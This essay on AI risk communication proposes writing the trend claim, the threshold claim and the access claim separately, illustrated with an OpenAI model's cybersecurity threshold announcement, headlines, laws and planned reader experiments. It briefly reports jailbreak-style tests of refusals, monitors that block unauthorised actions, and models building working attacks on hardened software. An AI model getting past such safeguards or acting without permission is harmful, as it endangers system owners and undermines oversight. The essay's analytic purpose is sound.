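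These findings are difficult to apply to AI because it is often unclear whether a warning was false. A tornado warning can usually be checked within an hour. When a company restricts a model, as with Claude Mythos, a quiet period afterward may mean that the warning was false or that the restriction worked. People who distrust the company will probably assume the warning was false, while people who trust it will probably credit the restriction, so the same quiet period could make the two groups disagree more. There are also too few AI warnings to calculate a meaningful false-alarm rate.

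### Experiments on AI messages

In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, using news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the immediate harms throughout.

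This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to make two claims about AI together, because one concern didn't crowd out the other. But the participants saw different kinds of risk, rather than a danger and a statement about the pace of progress. Someone could also be equally alarmed by both claims and still misunderstand how they are related, for example by thinking that each proves the other.

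No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether people confuse steady AI progress with new dangerous capabilities, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe a fictional model and randomly vary whether it was on trend and whether it had crossed a danger threshold. Half the participants would read both facts in one sentence, and half would read them in two. Everyone would then answer one question about general progress and one about the danger. If 40% of people answered both correctly after reading the single sentence, about 390 participants per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with separate sentences.

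The studies of health news, climate wording and official statistics mostly tested ordinary readers, who had little to decide after reading, so the results might not apply to people who act on claims about AI. A hospital's security team or a minister's adviser knows more than the average participant and can ask questions, but may have only a few minutes and a headline to go on.

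## Writing the two claims separately

People with only a few minutes to read about a new AI model might find what they need faster if writers stated the trend claim and the threshold claim separately. The convention below is this reference's own proposal. No company, newsroom or regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

### Three lines

The trend line describes how the model compares with past progress. The threshold line records whether the model has reached the threshold for one dangerous ability. The access line describes the safeguards and who can use the model.

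| Line | What to state | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Measure and version | Mistaking a changed index for a changed model, as when a revision turned a near-tie between Astra and Sol into a six-point gap |
| Trend | Comparison set | Mistaking one company catching up for the whole field speeding up, as with Mythos |
| Trend | Period | Hiding a change of pace inside the trend line, as with o1 |
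| Trend | Distance from trend, in points and months | Calling every new record a leap |
| Trend | Interval | Treating ordinary scatter as news |
| Threshold | Harm, and who would cause it | Reading a rating for hacking as a rating for everything |
| Threshold | Exact threshold | Comparing different companies' levels as if they were the same |
| Threshold | Verdict: rule out, cannot rule out or meets | Turning a precaution into a finding |
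| Threshold | Deciding evidence | Listing scores that don't support the conclusion |
| Threshold | Elicitation | Mistaking a weak test for a weak model |
| Threshold | Who checked it | Mistaking a company's view of its own model for an outside finding |
| Threshold | What would change the verdict | Keeping a precautionary label forever |
| Access | Safeguards and permitted users | Judging a model's ability from its release terms |

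Each line needs its own date and has to make sense alone, because people will quote the lines separately. Writers shouldn't join them with "so" or "therefore", since neither claim proves the other.

The writer should put "unknown" in a field when nobody has published the information and "withheld" when someone is keeping it secret. Leaving the field out would make the statement look more complete than it is.

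Developers have good reason to withhold some of the deciding evidence, because publishing it could help attackers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which provides a statement for the report. Readers still have to trust that body, but they don't have to rely on the company's word alone. If the evidence concerns an unfixed software flaw, the developer can write "withheld until fixed" so that readers know when to ask again.

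A company could choose whichever comparison makes it look best. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The original comparison showed that Gemini was improving, but not that it had reached expert level. The convention therefore requires the trend for the whole field wherever one exists, and makes the company's own trend optional. The evidence for a threshold verdict must include a comparison with people or a score set in advance.

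A vague threshold such as "many hardened systems" is still vague when quoted exactly. But if the quotation appears next to the evidence used to judge whether the threshold was met, readers can see that "many" was based on, say, two products. If the developer hasn't said how many systems count as "many", the writer should say that the number is unknown.

The interval depends on what the writer is claiming. According to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance and misstate uncertainty. For example, Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is exact for the benchmark's 41 flaws but less certain as an estimate for similar flaws in general. Even if the 41 were a random sample, the true success rate on such flaws could be as low as 93%.

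"Independently checked" is also ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Writers should therefore name the checker, describe its access to the model and state who controlled publication. SecureBio, which assesses models' biological risks, published its report on GPT-5.5 independently of the developer, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

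### OpenAI's Astra announcement in this form

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The table restates that announcement in the proposed form, using only what OpenAI had published by that day.

| Field | Astra on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend: measure, comparison set, period, distance and interval | Unknown; OpenAI compared Astra's hacking skill only with Sol's |
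| Harm | Severe cyberattacks, by malicious users or by the model acting without permission |
| Threshold (shortened) | OpenAI's Critical level: builds working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
| Verdict | Meets; on 7 August it was "cannot rule out" |
| Deciding evidence | Working attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system; product names withheld |
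| Elicitation | Recent-flaw test run with the access planned for vetted defenders, not the public settings; time and computing power for the expert-led attacks unknown |
| Who checked it | OpenAI; it named no outside evaluator for the verdict |
| What would change the verdict | Unknown |
| Safeguards and access | Unreleased; a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities first, followed by more defenders; monitors can stop unauthorised actions |

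The announcement already contained most of the threshold line, so following the convention wouldn't have taken much extra work. Its largest omissions were the trend and what would change the verdict. OpenAI could have covered the second in a sentence saying, for example, what it would conclude if outside testers failed to reproduce the attacks.

The access line could also include evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI has other layers of protection, so the figure doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed against the whole system.

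A company could publish the full table in its system card and put a shorter version at the top of its announcement:

As of 1 September 2026, it is unknown whether Astra fits the trend of past AI progress in general, because OpenAI has not published a score that compares them. As of that date, Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, according to OpenAI's own tests. It built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system, but OpenAI has not named an outside evaluator who confirmed the verdict. Astra has also not yet been released, and a small group of testers will get its most advanced hacking abilities first.

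Later that month, Epoch AI's data made it possible to fill in the trend:

> **Trend (updated September 2026):** Astra's score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is on trend, within the expected range of 162.0 to 170.8. It is 0.7 points above the line through record-holding models since September 2024, which puts it less than three weeks ahead of the trend.

This doesn't affect the threshold line, which would need its own update to include Irregular's outside tests.

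### A misleading headline in this form

The Help Net Security headline "AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections" is about research by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has some basis, since two models did beat the pace AISI had estimated. But "is speeding past" suggests a lasting acceleration, which AISI hadn't established, and a worried reader could also take it to mean that AI had crossed a danger threshold.

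| Field | What the headline tells readers | What AISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Unknown | Length of hacking task a model can finish 80% of the time |
| Comparison set and period | Unknown | Leading models since late 2024 |
| Distance from trend | Faster than projected | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well ahead of a doubling every 4.7 months; unclear whether the trend had changed |
| Interval | Unknown | Without a limit on the text a model could produce, success rates would have been too high for reliable estimates |
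| Threshold verdict | Unknown | None; the data don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold |
| Safeguards and access | Unknown | Not part of the trend estimate |

A more accurate headline would be "Two AI models beat expected pace in UK hacking tests". It makes only the trend claim, limits it to the models AISI tested, and doesn't predict that the faster pace will continue.

The limit on text also shows that elicitation can affect a trend claim. If testers relaxed the limit for new models but not for old ones, part of the apparent progress would come from the change in testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends always grading models the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to bring out each model's best performance. The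 measure field should therefore mention any change in how much help or computing power the models got.

### Two sentences for journalists

Few news stories have room for 13 fields. Two sentences can usually cover the essentials:

> [Model] is [ahead of / on / behind] the trend in [general AI ability], according to [source]. Separately, [source] [ruled out / could not rule out / found] that the model can [specific harmful act]. [Who] can use the model.

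For Astra in late September 2026, a journalist could have written:

> GPT-6 Astra's general ability is about what the past two years of progress would predict, according to Epoch AI's index. Separately, OpenAI concluded from its own tests that the model can break into some well-protected software by itself. The company restricts who can use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

The journalist could cut either sentence without making the other misleading. If nobody has measured the trend, the first sentence should say so.

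Headlines often have room for only one claim, so the writer should choose the one the story is about and avoid words that could cover both, such as "leap", "breakthrough" and "inflection point". A precise headline needn't be longer. On 8 August, iClarified reported in a headline that Astra "Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause". "OpenAI Can't Rule Out 'Critical' Hacking Ability in Astra, Tightens Controls" is more accurate and slightly shorter than the full headline.

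Readers might take a warning less seriously if they have just read that progress is ordinary. They could think "on trend" means that nothing has changed, and caveats in science stories lower readers' confidence. When people need to act quickly, the threshold sentence should therefore come first, and the trend sentence shouldn't start with "but" or "only". Separate wording may also make a warning easier to act on, because "can break into some well-protected software" gives a security team more useful information than "a historic leap". Nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

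Some warnings will sound weaker because the evidence is weaker. "Cannot rule out" should sound less certain than "meets". A writer can convey urgency in the access line by reporting that a company is restricting a model even though it isn't sure the model is dangerous.

### Dated corrections

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry conditions for their validity and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Public claims about models need a similar rule:

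1. Keep the old statement visible, with its date, and add the new one above it.
2. State what changed: the model, the measure, the evidence, the safeguards, or the writer's understanding.
3. Call it a correction if the statement was wrong when the writer made it, and an update if it was right then but no longer is.
4. Publish a changed threshold verdict within 72 hours and a changed trend score within 30 days.
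5. Put the change where readers saw the original claim, including in the headline if the headline was wrong.

An index revision that moved Astra from 166 to 169 calls for an update. Fortune stated in August that OpenAI had determined Astra presented a Critical risk. If Fortune's only basis was OpenAI's post, which used the word "may", the statement would need a correction, even though OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion two weeks later.

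The two deadlines come from laws on related matters. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and large developers 30 days to publish a changed safety framework. A threshold verdict deserves the shorter deadline because people may be deciding how to protect themselves. New York law also provides a small precedent for penalising uncorrected statements. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer could pay $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in its state registration, though the registration covers matters such as ownership and contacts, not what a model can do.

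Dates matter most in statements that AI can't do something. The headline of TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* doesn't include a model or a month. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This may or may not contradict the headline, depending on what "reliable" means, but later readers of the article should have been told about it. A dated version, such as "As of January, no tested model could", would remain an accurate record of what was known at the time.

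### A checklist for readers

1. Is the claim about the pace of progress, a danger, or both? If one word covers both, look for separate evidence for each.
2. Which measure and version does the trend claim use, against which models, and since when?
3. Is the gap larger than the usual scatter between models?
4. Who could cause which harm, and what would the model add to what they can already do?
5. Is the verdict "rule out", "cannot rule out" or "meets"? "May" and "treated as" usually indicate the second.
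6. How closely did the test resemble the harm, and how hard did the testers try to get the model's best performance?
7. Who checked the result, and who decided what they could publish?
8. Who can use the model, and with which safeguards?
9. How old is the claim, and has anything changed since?

If questions 2 and 3 have no answer, the trend claim is only an impression. If questions 4 and 5 have none, the threshold claim is too vague to act on. Someone who must decide quickly whether to take precautions should start with questions 5 and 8, because a possibly dangerous model that is open to everyone needs more urgent attention than one only a few vetted testers can use.

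### What existing rules require

In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI testing as "only beginning to emerge". The international network's guidance tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. Some other rules cover parts of interpretation.

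| Rule | Closest match to the convention | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Scores that would rule an ability in or out; what would change the conclusion | Covers only chemical and biological benchmarks; no trend statement |
| US misuse guidance | Added risk compared with existing tools; limits of the tests | Voluntary draft without set verdicts |
| EU code of practice | Valid and reproducible tests; updated reports | No short public statement of both claims |
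| California's SB 53 | Published summaries of risk assessments; ban on misleading statements about risk | No set verdicts; the ban doesn't cover claims about pace |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a regulator that can write detailed rules | The same gaps unless the regulator fills them |

STREAM comes closest to the proposed threshold line and is much more thorough. McCaslin and colleagues set 28 criteria, refined with help from 23 experts. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate that an ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before the test. In their invented example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, but a score of 60% or more is only some evidence that the model has it. A low score can therefore justify "rule out" even when a high score on the same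 test would not justify "meets".

Developers must also describe any notable disagreement about the results and how much time their staff had to consider them before release. The proposed convention leaves out both details to save space, but they would help readers judge a close decision. STREAM also requires a forecast of how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. That forecast covers one dangerous ability, so it doesn't replace a comparison with the general trend.

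STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A report could get full marks even if the tests were badly flawed, as long as it gave readers enough information to notice the flaws. STREAM also excludes uplift studies and attempts to break safeguards. Developers could use STREAM for the full report and the three-line convention for the announcement that most people read.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), published by NIST, is voluntary guidance on the whole process of managing misuse risk. It recommends comparing a model's risk with that of tools attackers already have, and making allowance if attackers could put more effort into eliciting the model's abilities than the testers did. It also suggests forecasting a model's abilities before training by looking at similar models, which resembles a trend estimate. But it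 doesn't recommend that developers publish how far the finished model was from that forecast, and it provides no standard wording for a verdict.

CSIS builds on the same idea of added risk and recommends reporting which human or physical obstacles remain and whether the ability also helps defenders. The convention doesn't list these separately, but writers can include the obstacles in the harm field and any benefit to defenders in the access line. Astra's ability to find flaws, for instance, also helps the people who fix them.

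The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, requires a model's evaluations to be reproducible and valid both under test conditions and in the real world, according to the international network. METR (2025) links to the code in a safety framework document with headings for independent assessors, updates to model reports, and estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. Such a timeline legitimately combines the two claims, because it uses a trend to forecast when a model will cross a threshold, but each claim still needs separate evidence. The full model reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the code doesn't guarantee that the public will see a clear verdict.

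A developer could fill in the proposed fields once and reuse them in its legal reports, system card and announcement, which would limit the extra paperwork that companies may worry about. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* takes a similar approach by offering a single format for reports on internal use that suits three sets of rules, including the EU code.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The summaries must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and can appear in a system card. A developer could meet these requirements without stating what would change its conclusion or how the model compares with past progress.

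The law also forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a model could be below all of OpenAI's thresholds and still pose a catastrophic risk under the law. Anyone filling in the harm field should state whose definition they are using.

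This ban protects readers from false claims about danger more than from false claims about progress. A company that wrongly called its model a leap in general ability wouldn't break it unless the statement also misled people about catastrophic risk, though advertising or securities law might apply. The ban doesn't cover journalists or independent evaluators.

Developers don't break the rule if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even so, a commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The required summaries limit how much companies can leave out, and dating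 a statement and including its evidence would help a company show that the statement was reasonable. But companies could still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, where nothing obliges them to mention it.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar reporting duties and a similar ban. DWT reports that fines start at $1 million for a first violation and go up to $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's agency, New York's regulator will have broad power to write detailed rules, so it might be able to require a standard form for verdicts. But DWT warns that the federal government could challenge both states' laws.

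New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already get in a similar form from a public source, unless that source is another foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk just because a rival's chatbot gives the same help. This prevents each new model from looking harmless compared with the last.

Both states let developers remove details to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law) requires a developer to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. In a short announcement, a developer could give similar notice with the convention's "withheld" label and a few words of explanation.

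### An experiment

Researchers could test the convention with a fictional model called Vega. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read the combined wording: "In line with two years of steady progress, Vega now meets its developer's critical threshold for hacking." The other half would read the same facts separately: "Vega's general ability is in line with two years of steady progress. In a separate finding, its developer says it meets the company's critical threshold for hacking."

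Everyone would then answer two questions without looking back at the text. The first would be whether Vega's general ability is ahead of, in line with or behind past progress. The second would be whether tests had shown that Vega has the dangerous ability, shown that it doesn't, or been inconclusive. Both would include the option "not stated in the text". With four options each, someone guessing at random would get both right about 6% of the time.

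The main result would be the share of people who answered both correctly. If that share was 50% with the combined wording, the researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. They should recruit about 430 per group in case a tenth drop out. The two texts should be as close in length as possible, so that the researchers don't mistake the effect of extra explanation for the effect of separating the claims.

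Correct answers alone wouldn't show whether people let one claim influence the other. To test this, the researchers could also randomly describe Vega as on trend or ahead of trend while keeping the danger verdict the same. If readers of the combined text were more likely to think the danger was confirmed when Vega was ahead of trend, they would be treating fast progress as evidence of danger. Suppose the ahead-of-trend description raised the share who thought the danger was confirmed from 50% to 60% with the combined wording and had no effect with the separate wording. Detecting that difference would take about 780 people in each of four groups, or about 3,100 in total.

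The study should also check whether separate wording weakens warnings. Participants could imagine that they run a hospital's computer systems and decide whether to install security updates this week or wait for the usual monthly date. If half would update this week with either wording, the researchers would need about 1,240 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of five percentage points or more. A study with 390 people per group could therefore show that the convention improved understanding but miss a modest drop in the share who would update this week.

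Results from the general public might not apply to security staff, officials or journalists, who are harder to recruit. With 100 professionals per group, a study could reliably detect only a large improvement, such as a rise from 50% to 69%. Researchers could pool the results of several smaller studies that used the same texts and questions.

A second trial should test whether news stories keep the two claims separate. Researchers could randomly give journalists an announcement in the combined or separate form and ask them to write a headline and opening paragraph. People who didn't know which form each journalist had received would check whether the story kept the verdict and avoided unsupported claims about pace. This trial should start from announcements that combine the two claims, unlike the trial of health press releases, most of which were already careful.
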